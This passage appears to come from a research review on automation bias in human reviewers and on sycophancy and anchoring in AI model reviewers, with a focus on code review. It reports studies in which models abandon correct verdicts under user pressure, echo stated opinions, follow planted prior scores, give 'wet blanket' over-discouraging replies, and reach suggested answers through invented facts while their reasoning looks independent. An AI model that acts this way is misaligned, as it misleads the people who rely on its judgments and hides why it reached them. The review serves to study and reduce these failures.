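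The evidence that people search for confirmation is thinner. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights with automation failures, the pilots tended afterwards to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This suggests that they interpreted the situation to fit the machine's report, though the false memories could also have formed later, while they were explaining their decisions. Eye tracking doesn't help much, because a radiologist who stares at a marked region may be testing the mark or looking for reasons to believe it.

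### The effort of objecting

Accepting a model's verdict usually takes one click, and disputing it takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied that difference in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but actually prepared by the researchers, and the workers had to judge whether it was correct. Some workers, chosen at random, had to type in the right value when they rejected a figure, while the others could reject it with a click.

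The workers who had to type a value rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong ones, as one would expect if they were saving effort, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for who the workers were and how long they took. Beck and colleagues present the result as a loss of engagement, which fits the extra errors accepted, but some workers may have looked for the right value and found that the AI already had it. The requirement is still a poor choice for a team that uses people to catch a model's mistakes if missing an error does more harm than rejecting a correct figure.

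Offering a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Half of the workers could earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 for the task if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter, or lack of effort may not have been the main problem. Workers caught 82% of figures with garbled digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke one of the definitions in the instructions. Someone who hasn't understood a definition will accept the wrong figure however hard they look. No group extracted the figures without a suggestion, so it is impossible to tell how many of the accepted errors were due to automation bias.

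The strongest predictor of accuracy was the workers' attitude to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of them completed a survey about AI and automation, and those with a less favourable view caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. The task also suited sceptics, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. If sceptics rejected 10 percentage points more of both the wrong and the right figures than enthusiasts did, they would be 1.4 points more accurate on this task but 9 points less accurate when checking a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

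### Catching mistakes in court files

Reviewers don't always follow a model's wrong verdict. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students to check debt-collection cases from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff in a case that the defendant hasn't contested, so often only the court checks the claim. A randomly chosen group of the students worked with an AI assistant, which recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted supporting passages from the case file.

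Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but these losses were smaller than the gains from its correct advice. On six of the seven requirements, students and assistant together were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. These differences are not statistically significant, but students who merely copied the assistant would only have matched its accuracy.

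There is little sign that aided students were worse at catching defective cases, which are so rare that a drop there might not show in overall accuracy. Aided students caught 94% of the 18 cases in which the plaintiff had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, while unaided students caught 61%. Of the 19 cases with a defect in the debtor's address, the aided group caught one fewer than the unaided group.

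The assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so students had good reason to follow it. The quotations probably also helped, because checking a quoted date against the file is much faster than finding the date in some 55 pages. But every aided student saw the quotations, so the study can't show how much they helped. More information about a verdict doesn't always help. In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, people who saw the AI's steps followed its wrong verdicts more often.

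### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Experience seems to help reviewers resist a wrong suggestion, although researchers can't randomise it. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists at every level were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced readers 25% and the most experienced 46%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper contrast among nine readers who looked for bulges in brain arteries. On scans where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

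Yet the readers in the study by Taib and colleagues were experienced too, and they missed far more cancers when the AI flagged nothing. Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against missed problems, as training did in the crew experiment. An expert can inspect a false alarm and recognise it as false, but has nothing to inspect when the AI flags nothing. The comparison is only suggestive, because the missed cancers and the false alarms were in different images. Of these studies, only the one on teachers randomised the direction of the error, and there the AI label made a difference only when the grade was too harsh.

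General education and confidence with technology don't appear to protect a reviewer the way experience of the task does. Teachers with postgraduate degrees and those who were confident with technology were swayed more than others by the harsh AI grade, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

The evidence on workload varies in quality. Rastogi and colleagues varied the time per item in their small experiment, and people rejected more of the planted errors when they had more time. Beck and colleagues only recorded how long people took. Slower workers accepted fewer wrong figures and rejected more correct ones, but they may have been more cautious to begin with. The law students had up to ten minutes per case, while attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four, so the court's staff might check the assistant's quotations less carefully than the students did.

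A popular remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers answerable for their decisions. Dratsch, in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, suggests that people who feel accountable are less prone to the bias. Mosier and colleagues tested this by randomising how much their pilots would have to account for their performance, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this correlation doesn't show that feeling accountable caused either.

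People behave differently depending on what an evaluator can see. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories. They chose a category, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. An HR specialist's rating would influence who got further work at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen group, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see.

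Almog's *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases when switching was visible, compared with 30.5% in private, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about 10% longer on their first answers without getting more of them right, and they became no better at choosing when to switch. Even in private they relied on the AI too little, since always following it would have made them right about 85% of the time. A second experiment, with 220 people, produced a similar fall when the only consequence was that a researcher would go over their AI use with them in a short video call.

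The workers were right to expect a penalty for using the AI. Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers for the same task, and tied their pay to the accuracy of the person they were matched with. They still marked people down for using the AI, and switching to its answer three times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. In Almog's model, if the penalty for each switch is worth about a third of a correct answer, workers do best to switch only when their confidence in their own answer is below about 52%. Without the penalty, that threshold would be 85%, the AI's accuracy.

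A team that displays how often each engineer agrees with the model would probably get more disagreement in the same way. The workers in Almog's study rejected good advice as well as bad, so not all of the extra objections would identify bugs the model had missed.

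## What a stated view or earlier score does to a model reviewer

An engineer's verdict can reach a model reviewer in three ways. The engineer may state it in the request, as in "Looks fine to me, can you check it?" They may dispute a bug the model has reported. Or the software may leave an earlier score or label in the model's input, perhaps without the engineer knowing. Researchers mostly study stated opinions and objections as sycophancy, and leftover scores as anchoring bias.

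### How models come to agree with people

Training on human ratings is the usual explanation for sycophancy. As Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) recount in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that dialogue models echo the views their users state. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy across the assistants then in production. They also found that people, and the models trained to predict people's preferences, often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, which Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) cite in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*.

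Yang and colleagues doubt that human ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training: predicting general text, imitating example answers, and learning from preferences. Copies from before the preference stage were, on average, about as sycophantic as the finished models. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On opinion questions, even the copies trained only to predict text sided with the user about 72% of the time. Those copies were also the most likely to give up a correct answer when the user pushed back, so later training had somewhat reduced that tendency.

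This doesn't fully rule out human raters as a cause, because the example answers may come from older models that had been through preference training. The raters' tastes could then have entered at that earlier stage.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared the answers people chose with those they rejected in three large datasets. In one, the chosen answer agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of this preference is harmless, because people also chose agreement when the user was right. But in the dataset from an open website where users vote on answers, the gap reached 23 points for moral claims that the researchers' grader had marked as invalid. In the dataset with the smallest overall gap, whose raters came from five countries,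 people slightly preferred disagreement on such claims. Who the raters are and what instructions they get seem to matter a good deal. A team that tunes a model reviewer on its own engineers' ratings should therefore look separately at the cases where the engineer was wrong.

### An opinion in the request

Recent models still often follow wrong suggestions. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, gave five models questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical figures. They kept the questions a model had answered correctly and asked them again with a wrong answer added. They worded the wrong answer in five ways: as a flat statement, a stated belief, an expression of confidence, a claim of authority, and a claim that others agreed. Half of the experiment put it in the original request, while in the other half the model answered first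 and then received it as a reply. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | Flat statement in the request | All five wordings, in the request | All five wordings, as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79% | 43% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 40% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67% | 60% | 54% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 53% | 37% | 11% |

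Some of these reversals might have happened on a second run anyway, particularly on the pathology questions, where the wrong answer was the opposite of the right one. But that can't explain the differences between wordings. On average, a flat statement in the request changed 58% of answers, a claim of authority 45%, a stated belief 30% and an expression of confidence 24%. Perhaps a flat statement looks like a fact supplied with the task, while "I'm certain" marks the same words as somebody's opinion. If this carries over to code, an engineer who writes "this change is safe" would influence the model more than one who writes "I think this is fine".

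The last two columns show that a model's resistance to opinions in the request is a poor predictor of its resistance to objections raised after it answers. Grok 4.2 Reasoning adopted the wrong answer in 37% of cases when the request included it, but in 11% when it came after the model's own answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer more often when it came after the model's own answer. A team whose model will face both opinions in the request and later objections needs to test its resistance to each.

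Information about the engineer can bias a model reviewer even if the engineer states no opinion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages designed to draw agreement, sometimes with a profile of the user placed directly before the message. With the profile, the models agreed with something they should have corrected or qualified 7 percentage points more often. An earlier conversation that revealed a person's character and views also increased this agreement, even when that person was not the user. Long neutral text slightly reduced it. A chat assistant that remembers its user is therefore a worse choice for a second opinion than the same model in an empty session.

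A model's verdict also depends on whether it is answering the person whose work or conduct it is judging. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares models' independent verdicts on posts about personal disputes with their replies to the people who wrote them. It reports that Claude had the lowest rate of switching from "at fault" to "not at fault", at 27.7%. On contested opinions, models usually shifted less, from disagreement to partial rather than full agreement.

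In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, the model in the table. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This matters for reviewing because a developer can lower a model's rate of agreement just by making it more negative. An engineer with a sound code change then gets more false alarms, and the drop in agreement doesn't show whether the model finds more bugs.

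### The author's name

Telling a model who wrote a text can also change how the model judges it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no source and once with each of nine supposed authors, such as "a person", "a person from China" or a named AI model.

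Average agreement was above 90% when no source was given. Attributing the same statements to a person from China lowered it in all four models, by up to 6.2 points for DeepSeek Reasoner. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek and 14 for Grok 2, while OpenAI's o3-mini moved by less than 3. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to hold the official view, so it was judging whether the author should be making the argument rather than the argument itself.

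Telling a model that it had written a statement slightly lowered agreement in three of the four models, so one can't assume that a label will shift agreement in the expected direction.

These are ratings of opinions on charged subjects, and the large effects came from the most charged ones. A senior engineer's name on a code change may affect a model's verdict much less, or not at all. But a team loses little by removing the name, since it rarely helps a model find a bug.

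### Pushback after the verdict

An engineer who disputes a model's finding may be right, so a model reviewer should be able to change its verdict, and should do so more readily when the objection is correct. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether models do this, using multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. The study gave one model the other's answer and full reasoning, either as the user's next message or side by side with its own answer for comparison.

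Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it came from a user, while GPT-4o mini adopted it less often. Llama 3.3 70B switched from a correct answer 80% of the time in conversation and 43% of the time in the comparison. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 24% and 13%.

The wording of the objection mattered even more, and flat assertion was again the strongest form of pressure. "The answer should be C", with no argument, changed 84.5% of answers across the eight models, while the rival's full reasoning changed 56.1%. A formal request to assess the answer C, also without reasoning, changed only 24.1%.

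In all these conditions, models switched away from wrong answers more often than right ones, so they were not simply yielding. After "The answer should be C", they switched 93% of the time when C was right and 76% of the time when it was wrong. In the side-by-side comparison, these rates average 56% and 31%. Whether switching helps overall depends on how often the objections are right. Kim and Khashabi chose their questions so that about half were, and at that rate even the blunt assertion improved accuracy. If only 30% of an engineer's objections were right, then in 100 disputes the blunt assertion would correct 28 wrong verdicts and overturn 53 right ones, a net loss of 25. The comparison would correct 17 and overturn 22, a net loss of 5.

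This supports Kim and Khashabi's advice that someone who disputes a model's answer should open a new session and present both positions for evaluation. The models they tested are old by now, but the procedure takes almost no effort.

*Jagged Judges*, a 2026 paper from Meta, applied similar pressure to nine model judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did tasks such as deciding whether a text was safe, toxic or written by an AI. After each verdict, the researchers challenged the judge for ten turns with mild doubt, a counterargument, a claim of expert authority, or a made-up report that three independent reviewers all disagreed. In another version, a second model wrote each challenge in response to the conversation so far.

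On yes-or-no tasks, mild doubt overturned 14% of verdicts on the first turn and 27% by the tenth. Over the same turns, the share rose from 32% to 44% with the invented reviewers and from 31% to 55% with the persuading model. The persuading model was still overturning more verdicts at the end, whereas repeating a mild challenge had little effect after the second turn. Scores on a five-point scale were more stable at first. Mild doubt moved only 0.5% of them by two points or more on the first turn, but the persuading model had moved 45% that far by the tenth.

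The rise from turn to turn is some of this literature's clearest evidence of bias. An engineer's first "are you sure?" may carry a little information, since people tend to object when something looks wrong to them. Repeating the question adds none, so a reviewer that weighed the first message properly would have no reason to change its judgment after the second.

In *Jagged Judges*, between 56% and 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those under the persuading model, so pressure lowered accuracy. But these figures don't show that the judges were worse than random at choosing when to yield. Every challenge argued against the judge's first verdict, so a judge that was right on 60% of the items and changed its mind at random would also make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction. Testing this requires separate switch rates for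 right and wrong first verdicts, which Kim and Khashabi report but *Jagged Judges* does not.

The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers picked borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by the scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the persuading model did about as well as it had on the borderline items. None of the tasks involved code.

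Asking a model the same question several times, as many teams already do, doesn't reveal whether it will change its verdict under sustained pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine judges under repetition and trivial changes to the prompt, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Initial disagreement among the nine judges better predicted which items would flip.

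A model can also give in to argument in ways that a direct question wouldn't reveal. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had a simulated user talk to 13 assistants for five turns about 38 contested topics, such as the death penalty and free will. They counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if its final position followed whichever side the user took. The median rate was 50% when the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion and 79% when the user only argued. Most of these topics have no agreed answer, so following the user doesn't necessarily make an assistant less accurate. But a team can't establish how steady a model reviewer is by asking for its view; somebody has to argue with it.

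### An earlier score left in the context

Many systems score a draft, send it back for revision and then score it again, with the old score still in the judge's input. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the old score affects the new one even though nobody is pressing the model to agree with it.

The researchers used 20 texts that a model had written to be competent but unexceptional, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models scored every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules. The second added a note that the text was a revision. The third added the note, an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. The text was the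 same in all three. The researchers ran each combination of model, text and prompt 100 times at each of four settings of the models' randomness. This made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 gave a usable score.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores under the full version than under the plain one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Three other models' scores fell by 0.23 to 0.27, and Gemma 2 9B's and Llama 3.3 70B's fell by less than 0.1. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. Many of the texts were close to the pass mark, so the share that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points and the share that GPT-4.1 passed fell by 14.

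Code review was the least affected kind of task, with an average drop of 0.05 points compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the others. Code may give a judge more definite things to check than creative writing does. But the experiment included only five code reviews, too few to conclude that code is safe from the effect.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also found that, on one creative-writing text, a lower prior score didn't pull the judgement down further, whereas a lower number on the wheel of fortune did lower people's estimates. Without a prior score, GPT-4.1 had a 93% chance of giving the text a 5. With one, it was practically certain to give a 4, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The researchers call this a threshold-like response. One possible reason is that all four scores are below the pass mark, so the judge can infer from any of them that an earlier reviewer failed the text.

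The threshold pattern doesn't always hold, even for GPT-4.1. On a summarisation text, its score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the prior score, which is consistent with ordinary anchoring. A small Llama model partly reproduced the threshold pattern, while two larger ones hardly responded.

The same paper tests labels from a real system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. An older classifier had sorted 441 items into three categories and got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it rechecked the items without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when the old label was in its input. For the 219 items that the classifier had got right, the researchers planted a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the planted label on 17 of them (10.2%) when that label was shown.

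GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the classifier on 82% of the classifier's errors when it saw that label and on 66% when it didn't. Hiding the label let GPT-4.1 correct some additional errors, but most of the shared mistakes occurred because both models found the same cases hard or misread them in the same way.

Some of the shift may not be anchoring bias. The prior scores were random, but the judges could not detect that, and a real failing score would be some evidence that a text has faults. The simplest way to get an independent second score is still to delete the old one from the input.

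Every prior score in the experiment was a failing one, so the results don't show whether a high earlier score would make a judge pass bad work, a gap that matters especially to a team looking for bugs. The results also don't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number that came with it. The models tested, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were well behind the best available when the paper appeared in the autumn of 2026, and newer ones may be more or less affected. A team can test its own model in an afternoon by running stored items with and without the field that holds the earlier score.

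### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

If deleting the score is impractical, an alternative is to tell the model to ignore it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning that prior scores and attempt numbers must not influence the judgement. They also tested a prompt that required the model to work through each scoring criterion separately. Both tests used GPT-4.1, on one summarisation text and on the items from the compliance system that the old classifier had labelled correctly.

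| Prompt | Summary score without and with a prior score | Label accuracy without and with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 → 3.82 | 76.3% → 68.5% |
| Step-by-step | 4.46 → 3.83 | 68.0% → 62.6% |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | 74.4% → 74.4% |

On the summary, neither prompt reduced the drop. Step-by-step reasoning made it larger, because it raised the model's score when no prior score was shown and left it unchanged when one was. With the warning, prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had the same influence, but seeing a prior score still lowered the text's score by almost half a point.

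The warning reduced the share of correct judgements that changed to the planted label from 10.2% to 4.3%, without lowering accuracy. It was unclear whether step-by-step reasoning helped, and it lowered accuracy whether or not the model saw a label. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the old classifier's errors with the wrong label in view, both prompts doubled the share it corrected, from 11.3% to 22.5%. Removing the label as well raised that share to 29.7% with the warning and 36.9% with step-by-step reasoning, so a better prompt is useful but does not replace removing the label.

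Reasoning has been more effective at helping models resist a user's opinion. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with and without written reasoning after a suggestion such as "I think the answer might be B". When Qwen 2.5 had originally been right, it switched to the wrong suggestion 38% of the time without reasoning and 8% with it. For o3-mini, the rate fell from 5.5% to 1.3%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched more often with reasoning, rising from 8% to 17%. Most models switched more often when the suggestion came from "a Stanford professor", but the effect of reasoning was similar.

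Reasoning that fails to prevent sycophancy can make it harder to spot. In some cases where sycophancy remained, Feng and colleagues found that the model reached the suggested answer through calculation errors, invented facts or one-sided argument. The reasoning was almost the same in length, sentence structure and tone as reasoning produced without a suggestion. An engineer reading it would have to check the individual steps to discover that the model had not reached the engineer's opinion independently.

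Islam and colleagues showed that such reasoning helps determine the model's answer, rather than just justifying one already chosen. They took mathematical questions on which a model had given in to the user's opinion, replaced its reasoning with what it had written before seeing that opinion, and let it answer again. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of cases. The user's opinion had therefore often led to the wrong answer by changing the model's reasoning.

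### When a model should change its verdict

Suppose a model reports that a function crashes on an empty date, and the engineer replies that the calling code already rejects empty dates, which is new evidence. If the calling code is part of the input, the model should check it and withdraw the finding if the engineer is right. If it isn't, the model should report that the bug exists unless the caller rejects empty dates. A reply of "I don't think that's a bug" should change the model's assessment much less. By the earlier calculation for disagreements, a model that is usually more accurate than the engineer should keep its verdict when the only new information is that the engineer disagrees.

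Sometimes the engineer has the authority to decide the question. Kasneci and Kasneci, who study AI tutors, accept that a tutor may defer to a teacher's notation or a course's conventions. They count a response as sycophantic only if, after pressure to agree, the tutor blurs or endorses a misconception it should correct. In code review, the equivalent of those conventions is a team's decision about style or how much risk to tolerate. An engineer's stated view can settle such a question, but it can't settle whether a function crashes.

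Tests of sycophancy separate good changes of answer from bad ones in several ways. SycEval, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, counts changes towards the right answer separately from changes away from it. SycoBench-600 reports both how often a model capitulates and how selectively it accepts corrections, according to *FIGS* (2026). *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes BASIL, a method that distinguishes sycophantic answers from justified changes of belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that determines whether the user's claim is valid before judging the model's agreement. It matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92% of examples.

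Counting right and wrong changes doesn't show why a model changed its answer. A model that drops a false alarm because the engineer insisted has reached the right answer for a bad reason, and will drop a real bug just as easily. A team can detect this by keeping the code fixed and varying only the reply. For the empty-date finding, one reply only states disagreement, one cites a check that exists in the calling code, and one cites a check that doesn't exist. A good reviewer withdraws the finding only after the true citation. If the model withdraws it at similar rates after all three, it is responding to the objection rather than the evidence.

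When a model revises its verdict after reading a message, the new verdict is no longer independent, even if the change is justified. The log should therefore include the first verdict, the message, and the revised verdict.

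## Deciding who judges first

An engineer and a model can each pull the other's verdict towards their own, so a team that wants two opinions on a code change has to decide who reviews it without seeing the other's verdict. The four common arrangements differ a lot in how much time they take, but less in how often people follow a wrong verdict.

### Four arrangements

In the model-first arrangement, the model reviews the change and posts a verdict, which the engineer sees before opening the code, perhaps as a badge in a list of pull requests. The engineer then reads the change and decides. Only the engineer sees an anchor, provided the model's input contains nobody's opinion. Some breast-screening programmes similarly show the second reader the first reader's marks. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this with both an AI and radiologists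 as first readers. When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second reader overturned the opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI. A colleague's verdict may therefore anchor the second reviewer more strongly than a model's.

In the shown-together arrangement, the engineer sees the model's verdict beside the code. The engineer sees the same anchor but can start with the code, which may help a little. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of user reviews, people agreed with the summary more when it came first and were more sceptical when it appeared beside the reviews. Many experiments that describe a condition as "AI first" actually show the AI's answer and the work together.

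In commit-then-reveal, the human gives a verdict before seeing the model's. The team runs the model and stores its verdict where the engineer can't see it. The engineer reviews the change and submits a verdict with a confidence rating. The software locks that answer and reveals the model's, and the engineer then submits a final verdict, keeping or changing the first. Only the first verdict is free of the model's influence. Judge-advisor experiments follow the same steps. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) added a check after the reveal, in which participants had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, so that they could not dismiss the advice unread.

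In a blind comparison, the engineer and the model each review the change without seeing the other's verdict, so neither is anchored by it. The software compares the two verdicts and sends disagreements to a third party, who usually does see both.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a full review takes an engineer 20 minutes without the model's verdict and 12 minutes with it. An engineer who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 85% of the time disagree on 36 changes in 100, as calculated earlier. Suppose also that the engineer needs 5 minutes to reconsider each disagreement, and a third person needs 20 minutes to settle one.

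| Arrangement | Who sees an anchor | Human time per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | The engineer | 20 hours |
| Shown together | The engineer | 20 hours |
| Commit-then-reveal | The engineer, after a first verdict | 36 hours |
| Blind comparison | Neither reviewer | 45 hours |

Some evidence supports the assumption that people read faster when they can see a verdict. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in a national breast-screening programme spent a mean of 39 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. Some of the difference must be because the tagged examinations were easier.

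Blind comparison looks cheaper to an organisation that already pays two people to read everything. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* calculated the effect of replacing one of two human readers with an AI. Disagreements and other cases needing arbitration rose by 60%, but total reader time fell by 32%, even with each arbitration read counted as five ordinary reads.

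### What changes when people decide first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) was one of the early comparisons to use experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their own.

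Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw the AI's answers from the start and on 89% when they decided first. The gap is narrow partly because most of the findings were plainly absent. On findings the AI had flagged as present, the radiologists agreed with it 71% of the time when they saw its answers from the start and 65% when they decided first.

Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answers were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. On the findings with the most reliable answers, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its answers immediately. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who decided first, 91% for the others, and 94% for the AI alone. With 19 people, the difference between 90% and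 91% is too small to mean anything.

The radiologists who decided first made little use of the AI afterwards, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. By the earlier formula for disagreements, the AI was right on about two thirds of those that remained. These radiologists also found the AI less useful than the other radiologists did.

In a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, Pesapane and colleagues tested the same choice of who judges first by planting errors in an AI's ratings. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI ratings, 30% of which the researchers had secretly shifted by one category. This produced 360 readings with a wrong rating. The radiologists followed the error in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw the AI's rating first, and in 61 of 180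 (33.9%) when they saw it after their own first read.

The difference is 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +12 even if all the readings are treated as independent. The result is therefore consistent with deciding first preventing a third of these errors, or none. The two rates also aren't quite comparable, because the AI-second rate covers readers who abandoned a correct first impression, whereas the AI-first rate may include some who would have made the same mistake alone. Excluding those readers could make deciding first look worse.

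If the true difference is about this small, commit-then-reveal does little to protect the final verdict. Its main value is that it records the radiologist's first read. In each of the 61 AI-second errors, the radiologist had the right answer and then changed it, so a hospital that logs first reads could recover it. When the radiologist sees the AI's rating first and makes an error, the log contains only the wrong answer.

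Both rates roughly halved, to 17.8% and 17.2%, when the radiologists used heatmaps of the image areas that influenced the AI. They used the heatmaps only in the last of three rounds with the same images, so practice may have contributed.

Oddly, the breast radiologists readily gave up correct answers, while the veterinary radiologists hardly revised anything. One possible reason is that moving a rating by one category feels like a smaller concession than changing "absent" to "present".

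Fogliato and colleagues cite an online experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that deciding first reduces reliance on wrong advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about three quarters of the time. Some had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, people in these three conditions followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 64% and 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once. People without any AI did better, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time.

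The three conditions did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore evidence for putting some obstacle, such as a mandatory first decision, between a person and a suggestion, but not for that kind of obstacle over the others. Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, accuracy was about the same with and without an obstacle.

Deciding first can also lead people to use advice more. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People got 33% right without any help, 49% when they could consult ChatGPT from the start, and 67% when they were invited to answer alone before consulting it. Those who answered first sent ChatGPT about twice as many questions, 1.33 each compared with 0.63, perhaps because they had tried the puzzle and found it harder than it looked.

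ChatGPT's answers were always correct in this experiment, so asking it more often could only help. We don't know whether the same people would have resisted a wrong answer. The benefit also depends on people having to ask for the AI's answer, which they don't have to do when a code-review tool posts its verdict automatically.

### When the first answer becomes the anchor

An engineer who has recorded "safe" starts from that verdict, and changing it means admitting a mistake on the record. If the model disagrees and is right, the engineer may adjust too little towards its answer. This is also anchoring, but it leads to under-reliance on the model, and a team that worries only about automation bias can easily make it worse.

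Plenty of evidence shows that people underuse advice after giving their own answer. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, 377 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's judgment of whether the person was more likely to be over 21 or not, and could revise their estimate. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, while the AI's was 76.3%. Always adopting the AI's answer would have improved their accuracy by more than three times as much.

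People underused the AI's answers mostly when they were unsure. Half the participants knew that the AI answered "over 21" for 83% of people over 21 and about 30% of everyone else. Someone who puts the probability at 45% and hears "over 21" should move to about 69%, if the AI's errors are unrelated to their own. People in that range moved up by only 8 points. Those who were almost certain moved further. Their estimates went from an average of 2.5% to 32% when the AI contradicted them, although someone whose 2.5% was well calibrated should have moved only to about 7%. On average they stayed on their original side of 50%, so their yes-or-no verdict would not have changed.

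Telling people the AI's accuracy made almost no difference to how they revised, so showing it on the screen probably won't do much to reduce underuse.

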